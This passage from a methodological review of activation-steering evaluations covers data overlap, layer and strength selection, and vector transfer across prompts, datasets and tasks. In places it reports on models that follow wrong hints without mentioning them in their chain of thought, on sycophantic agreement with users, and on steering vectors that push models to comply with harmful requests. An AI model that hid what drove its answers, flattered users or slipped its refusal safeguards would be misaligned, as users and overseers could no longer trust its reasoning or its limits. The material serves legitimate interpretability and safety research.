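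The judge can also introduce overlap. GPT-4.1-mini helped write the scenarios and the descriptions of a suitable response, and it also judged whether the steered or unsteered response was better. Steered responses won up to 91% of these comparisons. The judge's instructions labelled the responses as steered and non-steered and always put the steered one first, so the judge may have favoured it because of its label or position. A better protocol would hide the labels and randomise the order. Feng and colleagues also compared their automatic judges with human experts and tested the vectors on PersonalityBench, a benchmark from another research group, where the average score nearly matched that of fine-tuning (9.60 against 9.61).

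Kaneko and colleagues' sentiment experiment similarly used the same dataset for the vector and the evaluation. They computed the vector from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and scored the steered text with a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2. If the classifier learned to treat a phrase typical of those reviews as positive, a vector that makes the model write that phrase would score well. A classifier trained on other data would remove this doubt.

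### Choosing the layer and strength

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, apply one selection rule to five steering methods. They use 40% of each steered dataset for extraction, 10% for development and 50% for testing. They try every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for methods that add a vector of length one, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They choose the setting with the best development score, excluding any that changes the model's next-token probabilities on everyday Alpaca instructions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1.

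The filter can affect results more than the method does. In one experiment on making Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, a principal-component vector produced 6.6% compliance on the development set with the filter and 52.4% without it. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the mean-difference direction from the activations raised compliance to 72.3%, but no version passed the filter, so the main results have no entry for it. A reader who saw only the filtered scores could wrongly conclude that some directions have almost no effect, because the filter excluded the settings at which they work.

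Some development sets are also very small. One of the three datasets for hallucinations about a given text has only 20 development prompts. An accuracy near 50% on 20 prompts has a standard error of 11 points. If 50 settings all had no effect and their errors were independent, the best would look about 2.2 standard errors, or 25 points, better than it is. With 200 prompts, the gap would be 8 points. The real gaps are smaller because all settings are tested on the same prompts and tend to err together. This noise doesn't inflate the scores Siu and colleagues report, because those come from separate test data. But it can lead them to choose a poor setting, which makes a method look worse than it is.

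Their searches sometimes seem to pick among settings that hardly differ. In Qwen2.5-7B, they used a vector from multiple-choice pairs to reduce made-up facts. With the filter, the search chose layer 21 and a strength of 2, which got 14.0% of the 200 development prompts right. Without the filter, it chose layer 9 and a strength of −3, which got 13.5%. Removing a filter only adds candidates, so the best score should not fall. The drop suggests that scores vary slightly from run to run, enough to change the chosen layer and even reverse the vector.

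For hallucinations about a given text, the search gave the multiple-choice vector a negative strength in four of five models. This is doubtful because the vector points from the incorrect answers to the correct ones, so a positive strength should push the model towards the correct answers. The contrast may have captured something other than accuracy, or the development set may have been too small to show the right sign. In either case, checking for a consistent sign is a simple way to test whether a vector has the effect its name suggests.

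Researchers can avoid much of this search by fixing settings with a rule. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) always used the layer just past the middle. They chose the strength once, using held-out training examples from the GSM8K maths problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and kept these settings for three other models and three other datasets. Unlike the other studies here, they add the vectors during fine-tuning and remove them before testing, so their results are evidence about how to select settings, not about how well steering works.

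Their preferred method raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 5.0 percentage points on the combination of Qwen model and dataset used to tune the settings, and by an average of 2.0 points on the other 11 combinations. Part of this difference comes from the dataset, since the two larger Qwen models also gained 3.3 and 4.6 points on GSM8K. The 2.0-point average is still the better estimate for a new task, because none of those 11 combinations influenced the settings.

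The rule worked less well for Llama-3.2-3B, where the average gain was only 0.2 points. On GSM8K, layers 10, 13 and 19 beat ordinary fine-tuning, but the prescribed layer 15 did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues found that a short search, scored on 500 held-back training examples, identified the best layer in both Llama and the small Qwen model. A fixed layer therefore needs checking in each new model family, but the check doesn't require test data.

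Kaneko and colleagues set the strength without looking at accuracy. On fixed development texts, they measure the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering (α = 0) and with it. They try a range of strengths and interpolate to find the one that gives a divergence of 0.05 per token, a target they fixed before looking at the test scores. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, this corresponds to moving one from 50% to about 65%.

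Setting the methods to equal divergence makes them comparable even when their vectors have very different lengths, since each method changes the output by the same amount. The ranking of the methods stayed the same at divergences of 0.01 and 0.10. But Kaneko and colleagues point out that equal divergence doesn't mean an equally precise change. One vector may mostly change truthfulness, while another mostly changes tone.

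### Tuning the strength on the target task

A vector computed on separate data can still adapt to the target task through its strength. Suppose that steering changes the score by

gα − kα²

where g is the benefit per unit of strength and k reflects the damage to the text, which grows faster than the benefit. The best strength is g/(2k), so it depends on the task.

Let k be 1 throughout, and let g be 2 on the data used to compute the vector, where the best strength is then 1. On a target task with g = 4, this strength raises the score by 3 points, while tuning on the target gives a strength of 2 and raises it by 4. On a target task with g = −2, where the vector works backwards, the original strength lowers the score by 3 points, while tuning gives a strength of −1 and raises it by 1. A search that allows negative strengths can therefore make a failed transfer look like a success, even though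 the vector pushes in the wrong direction.

Tuning like this passes on little information about individual questions. A choice among 50 settings carries at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, which is far too little to store an answer key. But the choice can still determine whether the vector helps or harms, and by how much.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, show that tuning on one task can affect others. Their method builds vectors automatically from questions that a model answered correctly or incorrectly. They use three fifths of each dataset to extract the vector, one fifth to choose the layer and strength, and one fifth for testing, repeating this over 15 random trials. They search layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32.

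The search chose strengths of up to 32 on a sycophancy dataset and up to 8 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell by 21 percentage points with the sycophancy vectors and 13 with the TruthfulQA vectors, averaged over models and versions of the method. When Cui and Chen capped the strength at 5, the average loss over both tasks fell to 9%. This smaller loss suggests that the strength caused much of the damage, though the directions may have caused part of it, since they also came from the target tasks. The search chose strengths by their accuracy on the development questions, which doesn't measure harm to other abilities.

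Cui and Chen found that a strength of about 1 and a layer near the middle worked best for most of their behaviour tasks, and they recommend these settings as defaults. The defaults use no information about a new target task. A researcher can then plan two final tests, one with the defaults and one with settings tuned on the target task's development set. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the gain comes from tuning.

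Choosing the strength on the target task is reasonable for someone who has spare labelled examples and wants the best performance on that task. The result then shows that the direction is useful once its strength is tuned to the task, but not that a vector prepared entirely beforehand would work.

### What to disclose

- The source and number of the extraction examples, and which people or models wrote them.
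- What the extraction, development and test sets share (items, templates, datasets or tasks), and the result of any overlap check.
- The data used to choose the layer, strength, sign and token position, with the number of development examples.
- All the settings tried, the rule for choosing among them, and any filter that excluded results. If the best strength was the largest one tried, a larger one might have worked better.
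- The data behind the judge or classifier, and whether the judge could tell which output was steered.
- How many times the researcher ran the test set, and what changed between runs.

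## Moving a vector to new prompts and datasets for the same behaviour

A vector that works on new questions from its own dataset may still fail when the prompt or the dataset changes. To test this, researchers compute one vector in each of several settings and try every vector in every setting. The results form a grid, with extraction settings as rows and test settings as columns. The diagonal cells show matched extraction, where a vector is tested in the setting it came from, and the other cells show transfer.

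### The grid and relative steerability

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) computed two vectors to make Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, transcribe a recording without being instructed to. For each vector, they ran the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, such as summarising, then took the difference between the mean activations at the last token of the prompt. One vector came from 50 recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and the other from 250 recordings in CommonVoice, which covers many languages.

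The table shows errors per 100 words on LibriSpeech and per 100 characters on CommonVoice when the prompt contains no instruction. The rates can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors.

| Vector computed from | LibriSpeech | CommonVoice |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 8.31 | 38.5 |
| CommonVoice | 8.58 | 38.7 |
| Random direction | 196.7 | 178.1 |
| No steering | 239.9 | 159.7 |

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a ratio for comparing the cells of such a grid. They call it relative steerability:

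relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here v_A is the vector from another setting A, v_B is the vector from the test setting B, and s is the size of the effect in B. A value of 1 means the transferred vector does as well as the matched one, and 0 means it has no effect.

Measured by the drop in errors, the CommonVoice vector has a relative steerability of 0.999 on LibriSpeech. When the prompt also asks for a transcript, the unsteered model makes only 4.18 errors per 100 words. The CommonVoice vector lowers that rate by 0.42 and the matched vector lowers it by 0.43, a ratio of 0.98.

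Transfer here is almost perfect, but the way the vector is built makes that likely. The same instructions create the contrast in both datasets, and the same recordings appear on both sides of the subtraction, so little that is specific to either dataset can remain in the vector. Baroudi and colleagues also chose the layer and strength using training recordings from both datasets, so only the direction was computed without the dataset it was tested on.

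Relative steerability compares two vectors in the same column of the grid. Many studies instead compare cells in the same row, testing one vector in an easy setting and then in a harder one. A drop in the vector's effect is ambiguous, because the vector may be a poor fit for the new setting or any vector may have little effect there.

### Changing the instructions around a question

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model, about traits such as sycophancy, political views and willingness to accept new goals. They used 40% of each set to extract the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. They worked with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and computed each vector as the mean difference in activations at the answer letter.

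They measured the effect with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. At each one, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They fitted a line to the average differences and defined steerability as its slope. With a slope of 1, raising the multiplier by one would turn an even choice between the answers into a 73% preference for the trait.

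The averages hid large differences between questions, even before the researchers changed any prompts. Every dataset contained some anti-steerable inputs, on which the vector pushed the model away from the trait, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the questions. (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later found that datasets steer better when the activation differences of their pairs point in similar directions.)

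Some of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the extraction pairs, which should keep them out of the vector. Steering still worked better when the positive answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset about accepting neutral goals and A in one about self-awareness. Balancing the pairs therefore leaves a bias in how the model responds to the vector, and collecting better pairs of the same kind can't correct it.

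For the transfer tests, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait. In a dataset about whether the model believes that humans are watching it, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. They put it either in the system message or at the start of the user's message. In two tests, they computed the vector from the standard prompt and applied it to prompts with the new sentence in the user's message. In two harder tests, they computed the vector from prompts whose system message encouraged or discouraged the trait, and the user's message in the test did the opposite.

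Steerability was lower on average after these changes, especially in Qwen. But the datasets ranked in much the same order, with a rank correlation between matched and shifted steerability of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This correlation measures only how well the order is preserved, so it would be 1 even if every effect fell by half.

Relative steerability measures the loss, but it becomes unstable when the matched vector has little effect. If each slope has an error of about 0.1, the ratio is off by a few percentage points when the matched slope is 2, but could take almost any value when the matched slope is 0.1. Tan and colleagues therefore left out settings with a matched slope below 0.25. They also gave all vectors for a dataset the same length, so that a longer vector wouldn't look like a better one.

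Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the difference in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability. The difference in unsteered behaviour was more closely related to how similar the two vectors were, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86. So a prompt that changes the model's behaviour also tends to change the direction of the vector, but the old vector apparently often still works. To the extent that the pattern holds, it is a problem for users who want behaviour that the model doesn't normally show, and they are the ones who need steering most.

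The two models mostly agreed on which datasets were steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for matched vectors. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They repeated the layer search for the worst datasets and found the same best layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the low scores. But matched tests use the same dataset for extraction and testing, so the low scores could come from poor vectors or from questions on which steering has little effect. Separating these explanations requires testing each dataset's vector on every dataset. The experiments covered only multiple-choice answers.

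### Changing the hint and the dataset

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026) has such a grid. Models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, a leaked grading rule or an insider tip that would be unethical to use. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before the answer. The steering vector is meant to make them mention the hint, and its effect is the change in the share of responses that do.

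The experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B. One set tested vectors across the four hints on GPQA, a dataset of graduate-level science questions. The other tested them across three datasets (GPQA, MMLU and the reasoning tasks of BBH), always with the professor's opinion as the hint. Each test setting had 129 to 165 questions.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B. These are its matched results for the professor's opinion, with 90% intervals:

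| Dataset | Layer | Responses that gained a mention | Responses that lost it | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 29% | 3% | +0.26 ± 0.07 |
| BBH | 3 | 13% | 3% | +0.10 ± 0.05 |
| GPQA | 15 | 22% | 16% | +0.06 ± 0.09 |

In 38% of GPQA responses, the vector changed whether the model mentioned the hint, but about as many responses gained a mention as lost one. Testing a random vector of the same size would show how many of these changes any disturbance would cause.

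Vectors computed in other settings worked about as well as matched vectors, which were computed in the test setting. Across all transfers in the three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the matched vector's effect in the same test setting (0.87 for transfers between hints and 0.97 for transfers between datasets). It correlated only weakly with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

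The high correlations are partly an artefact, because each transferred effect uses the same test questions and unsteered responses as the matched effect. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets. They attribute the remaining gap to noise in the smaller samples. The dataset grid also has only 18 transfer cells. Most of the effects are small, so the two transfers to MMLU in Gemma-3 12B probably account for much of the correlation.

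How the vector was computed mattered as little as its source. The researchers compared mean differences from the model's own responses, mean differences from template responses, and two kinds of trained vector, one of which targeted only a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem. On MMLU, all four had effects between +0.24 and +0.28 in Gemma-3 12B, although the trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mean differences. The BBH vector also worked on MMLU, even though its cosine similarity to the MMLU vector was only 0.04.

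Equal effects don't prove that the vectors are equally good. On MMLU, the matched effect was +0.28, +0.26 and +0.28 at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so the lowest strength already produced the full effect. A weaker transferred vector might have a smaller effect than the matched one at a strength of 1, which the main experiments didn't include.

The vectors had little effect on the smaller models, so there was little to transfer. Gemma-3 4B showed almost no effect on any dataset. Qwen-3.5 9B showed none on MMLU or BBH and an effect of +0.05 on GPQA with the professor's opinion, where 15% of 136 responses gained a mention and 10% lost it. These counts give a 90% interval of about ±0.07, so chance could explain the result. The researchers point out that the MMLU and BBH vectors also had positive effects on GPQA in Qwen, despite having none on their own datasets, but effects this small are at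 most weak evidence of transfer.

The choice of layer makes these null results harder to interpret. For each setting, the researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict whether a response mentions the hint, then steered at the layer whose probe scored best on the test questions. Choosing the layer on test data probably didn't inflate the steering effects much, since the probe's accuracy across hints was unrelated to how well steering worked. The greater risk is that the chosen layers were poor. The probes fitted their training data perfectly, and the chosen layer ranged from 1 to 33 in Gemma-3 4B. All four kinds of vector used the same layer, so a poor layer could produce a null result for all of them.

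The researchers also added the vectors at a different layer for each of the three datasets, and they warn that this makes the matched effects hard to compare. But each vector kept its own layer when tested on the other datasets in the grid. On MMLU, vectors added at layers 3, 10 and 15 all worked, so MMLU's large effect probably didn't come from a lucky choice of layer.

A vector can also stay effective on new datasets. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) steers models when a text in the prompt contradicts what they learned in training. It selects the direction and strengths on one dataset, NQ-Swap, and applies them unchanged to four others. On Mistral-7B, steering towards the model's own knowledge raised accuracy by 10.6 to 18.0 percentage points, and steering towards the text raised it by 1.8 to 21.2. The gain of 1.8 came on a dataset where the model already followed the text 92.9%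 of the time, so no vector could have added more than 7.1 points. Without vectors computed from each of the four datasets for comparison, the results don't show how much of the effect, if any, was lost in the transfer.

### Changing the wording, the language and the answer format

A vector for a task such as "give the opposite" should work however the prompt phrases the request. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (April 2026) tests this for function vectors, which researchers compute from prompts with solved examples. It covers six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 12 tasks, each with eight templates such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". This gives 56 transfers from one template to another per task and model, or 4,032 in all.

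The results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B leave out three tasks, on most of which steering barely worked in the first place:

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Capital of a country | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Capitalise | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 |
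| Colour of an object | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| First letter | 0.357 | 0.340 |

Over these nine tasks, accuracy averages 0.61 with the same template and 0.56 with other templates. Moving a vector between templates of the same style, such as two phrased as questions, worked no better than moving it between styles.

Most of the failures came from vectors that were already weak on their own templates. A vector's accuracy on its own template strongly predicted its accuracy on other templates, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 in the six models. For example, the drop for translation into Spanish came from a few templates that had produced weak vectors. Some of the correlation may reflect task difficulty, since an easy task gives high accuracy on every template. Once the task was known, cosine similarity between the vectors was almost no help in predicting transfer. In Llama, thousands of transfers failed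 even though the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

This test is easier than it looks because every template contains a word that identifies the task, so the transferred vector isn't the only source of that information. The accuracies are also the best over all the layers and strengths tested, which inflates the numbers in both columns of the table.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors can fail to transfer when more than the wording of the prompt changes. For each of seven relations between words, they computed function vectors from three kinds of prompt: English word pairs, word pairs in another language (usually French) and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, the vectors from word pairs and from multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular.

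Their test prompts contained examples of two relations, such as three pairs of English antonyms and two translations into French, followed by a new English word. Without steering, the model tends to translate the word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector from each kind of prompt. They also tried a second type of vector, which they call a concept vector. It sums the outputs of attention heads that respond similarly to the same relation in every format, rather than the heads with the largest effect on the answer. The table shows which token gained the most probability and by how many percentage points.

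| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su", as in "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts encoded both the relation and French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded starting an answer with a bracket. The matched vector worked, so the model could be steered on this prompt, and the other two vectors failed because of what they encoded.

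The pattern in the "salty" example was common across relations and models. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched but often lost them when the formats differed, while concept vectors had smaller, steadier effects. The researchers used all three formats to select the heads for both types of vector, so the steadiness of concept vectors still needs to be tested on a format that wasn't used for selection.

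Two differences from Opiełka and colleagues' work may explain why vectors moved so easily between the templates in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. Those templates varied the phrasing but kept the language and the form of the answer, except in tasks such as translation, where the language is part of the task. The vectors were also mean differences, and subtracting the mean for unsolved prompts in the same template cancelled part of the template. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of attention heads without subtracting anything, which leaves the format in the vector.

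### Stress tests at a fixed strength

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about steering under changed prompts. They use separate calibration questions to choose a steering strength for each method and model, then keep it fixed. One stress test adds a paragraph that presents the prompt as an evaluation by an AI governance body. Another replaces the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2. A third encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.

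The score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options. These are the results for the mean difference:

| Behaviour | Model | Unsteered | Steered | New role | New labels | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination | Llama-2-13B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
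| Hallucination | Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Refusal | Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The new role and the new labels each lowered the steered score by 0.01 on average, although single results moved by up to 0.11 in either direction. Base64 encoding lowered it by 0.19, to about 0.50 in every row. A model that can't distinguish the two answers would get the same score, so these models probably couldn't decode the questions. A refusal vector can't help a model choose the refusing answer if the model can't identify that answer.

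Ding and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the steered score under stress by the steered score on normal prompts, and they require a ratio of at least 0.80 in the worst case. This ratio doesn't isolate the vector's effect, because it never subtracts the unsteered model's score. In Llama-2-13B, adding the new role to the prompt raised the steered refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86. The added text may make the model refuse more even without the vector, but the main results don't include the unsteered scores needed to check this.

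The measure also makes the robustness test harder to pass for methods that steer well on normal prompts. The benchmark's criteria for control on normal prompts include a score of at least 0.70, but a method that scores 0.70 and falls to 0.50 under Base64 fails the robustness test because it keeps only 71% of its score. On the refusal questions, the mean difference in Gemma-7B was the only one of eight combinations of method and model to pass. Its steered score on normal prompts was 0.58, the lowest in the refusal group, so it kept 83% of its score when it fell to 0.48.

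The benchmark gives good evidence that the source vectors were weak. All eight combinations failed its criteria for control on normal prompts, before any stress test was applied. In Qwen, for example, the mean difference raised the refusal score only from 0.62 to 0.66, so there was little effect for a stress test to reduce. Another stress test recomputes the vector from 5, 10 or 15% of the pairs, which also tests the quality of the source vector rather than transfer.

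### Finding the cause of a failure

When a vector from setting A fails in setting B, measuring its effect in A and the effect of B's own vector in B narrows down the cause.

| A's vector in A | B's vector in B | A's vector in B | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | A real failure of transfer |
| Works | Fails | Fails | B doesn't respond to steering |
| Fails | Works | Fails | A's vector is poor |
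| Fails | Works | Works | A doesn't respond, but its vector is sound |

The antonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts belong in the first row if they work on multiple-choice questions. The weak Spanish templates belong in the third row. The Base64 results don't fit in any row because nobody computed a vector from encoded questions.

If both matched vectors fail, the researcher can't tell from the grid whether the vectors are poor or the setting is unresponsive. Testing whether the behaviour can change at all needs a stronger intervention, such as an instruction in the prompt or a vector trained at a different layer. Any vector will also look weak if the model already shows the behaviour 93% of the time without steering.

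A vector may also seem to transfer poorly because it was tested at too low a strength. Suppose the effect of a vector at strength α is α²/(α² + m²), where m is the strength that gives half of the maximum effect. Let m be 2 for the matched vector and 4 for the transferred one. At α = 1, the effects are 0.20 and 0.06, so relative steerability (the transferred effect divided by the matched one) is 0.29. At α = 16, the effects are 0.98 and 0.94, and relative steerability is 0.96. The transferred vector has the same effect as the matched one when applied at twice the strength.

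Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in real measurements. Pinto applied the same vectors in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools, then divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the steering strength. In each of the five cases that Pinto could score, the agent seemed to weaken the vector's effect at one strength and amplify it at another. The problem affects Tan and colleagues' results less because their slope covers seven multipliers, and they found similar trends with other ranges. Researchers who test only one strength can't tell whether a vector has lost its effect or needs a different strength, so they should measure the effect across the full range of strengths in both settings before concluding that the vector failed to transfer.

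## Moving a vector to a different task

Most of the transfers so far kept the task and changed the prompt, the dataset or the answer format. In practice, a vector may also have to work on a task that was not in the examples used to compute it. For example, a style vector computed from answers to short questions may be needed for emails, and a reasoning vector computed from school maths may be needed for competition problems.

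### Writing styles in summaries and emails

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone, emojis and rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, a stronger model wrote instructions to show it, instructions to avoid it, and questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?". Qwen and Llama answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. The vector is the difference between a model's mean activations over all tokens in the two sets of answers.

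The researchers used five of these questions to choose each vector's layer and strength, taking the setting that brought out the trait most strongly while keeping the text coherent. They then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails from PLUME, a benchmark in which each user has a set of writing preferences.

Many traits were weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so adding a style to them may be less natural for a model. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models. A few traits became stronger, most clearly tweet style, which had been among the ten weakest on the short questions in both models.

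However, the judge and the scale changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers to short questions from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2 for how well they matched the user's preference. Suppose a researcher converts the second scale to the first by mapping −2 to 0 and 2 to 100. A text without the trait might get 0 from the first judge and −1 from the second, which converts to 25. A text with a strong trait might get 95 from the first and 1 from the second, which converts to 75. Weak traits would then look stronger under the second judge, and strong traits weaker, even if the texts were identical. The increase in the tweet style's score fits this pattern, though it could also be real, since a short summary already resembles a tweet.

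The comparison also lacks vectors computed from summaries or emails. Without them, we can't tell whether the original vectors suit the new tasks poorly or whether any vector would have a weaker effect on those tasks. A better test would use one judge throughout and include unsteered texts and vectors computed from each new task.

One judge rated all the traits on the short questions, so the differences between them don't have this problem. Traits that shape the whole response, such as bullet points or a formal tone, steered well in both models, while rhyme and conditional expressions steered badly. Similarly, Cai and colleagues' vectors for RealControlBench worked better for writing in lowercase than for most other constraints, but no vector in any of three models made the answer end with the sentence "Hope this helps!". A constant vector pushes every token in the same direction, which suits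 a trait present throughout the text better than one that belongs in a single place.

PLUME's users also want several traits at once, usually four. Even on the short questions, combining two vectors lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the combination method. On the summaries and emails, most methods of combining four vectors produced, on average, no sign of the traits.

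### Role vectors against sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, got better results from vectors that seem less related to the behavior they targeted. They tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinion, in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic and Judge, from a public library. Each vector is the model's average activations while playing a role minus its average activations in its default persona, computed without any data on sycophancy.

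For comparison, Kelkar and colleagues computed a purpose-built vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice pairs in which only one answer agrees with the user. They tested all the vectors on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion first. Their main measure is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. Without steering, this gap was 1.01 in Gemma, which chose the agreeing answer 59.7% of the time, and 3.00 in Qwen, which chose it 84% of the time. The table shows how steering changed the gap and, in percentage points, the share of agreeing answers.

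| Vector | Gemma: gap | Gemma: agreeing answers | Qwen: gap | Qwen: agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors reduced the gap 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Measured by the model's actual choices, their effect was 103% of the purpose-built vector's in Gemma but only 62% in Qwen, where the Judge vector changed few answers.

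Gemma provides better evidence than Qwen that the role vectors themselves reduce sycophancy, even though its percentage is lower than Qwen's 98%, because random vectors also had a considerable effect on Qwen. At the same strength as the role vectors, random vectors shrank Qwen's gap 39% as much. At the purpose-built vector's setting, they had more than half of its effect. The three role vectors' effects were 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

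The role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, so the researchers subtract it, while they add the role vectors. In Gemma, the three role vectors have zero or positive similarity to the purpose-built vector, so the overlapping part should, if anything, make the model slightly more sycophantic. The reduction in sycophancy must therefore come from the rest of each role vector.

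The researchers computed the role vectors without sycophancy data but used such data to choose each vector's sign and strength from eight values. They tuned on half of the philosophy questions and tested on the other half, repeating the split with several random seeds. In each of the three test sets, 18 to 22 of the 150 questions were also used for tuning under another seed. This overlap probably had little effect on the results because there were only eight values to choose from. Using sycophancy data to choose the sign matters more.

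A role's name doesn't reliably indicate whether to add or subtract its vector. Scientist and Contrarian, two roles that Kelkar and colleagues left out of the main results, reduced sycophancy in both models, but the tuning added their vectors in Gemma and subtracted them in Qwen. A researcher going only by the name "Contrarian" would probably have pushed Qwen the wrong way. Including these two roles at their tuned signs would lower the average from 68% to 59% in Gemma and from 98% to 92% in Qwen. The names of agreeable roles were also a poor guide, since adding the vectors for Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator barely changed Gemma's sycophancy.

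The purpose-built vector also came from a different task than the philosophy questions it was tested on. Its examples came from surveys about politics and language-technology research. A vector computed from other philosophy questions might have worked better, and the roles' percentages would then be lower.

### Reasoning vectors on new problems

Cai and colleagues tested their MATH500 vectors on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 maths competition and 30 from AIME 2024. They kept the settings chosen on MATH500 and did no tuning on the new tasks.

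The first row of the table shows how many problems Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved without steering. The other rows show how many more or fewer they solved with each method.

| Method | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: AMC | Qwen: AIME | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: AMC | Llama: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 228 of 280 | 24 of 40 | 3 of 30 | 136 of 280 | 10 of 40 | 2 of 30 |
| Instruction in the prompt | −6 | −1 | +3 | +10 | −1 | 0 |
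| Mean difference | +7 | 0 | 0 | −7 | +2 | +1 |
| First component of activations | +7 | 0 | +4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| First component of differences | +4 | 0 | +5 | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Linear probe | +8 | 0 | +2 | +9 | +1 | −1 |
| Selected attention heads | +5 | −1 | +4 | −3 | +2 | −1 |

In Qwen, all five vectors helped on MATH500, four helped on AIME, and none helped on AMC. In Llama, the mean difference lowered the MATH500 score but raised the AMC and AIME scores. In Gemma-2-9B, steering changed the number of problems solved by at most two on MATH500 and one on AMC, and the model solved no AIME problems with or without steering.

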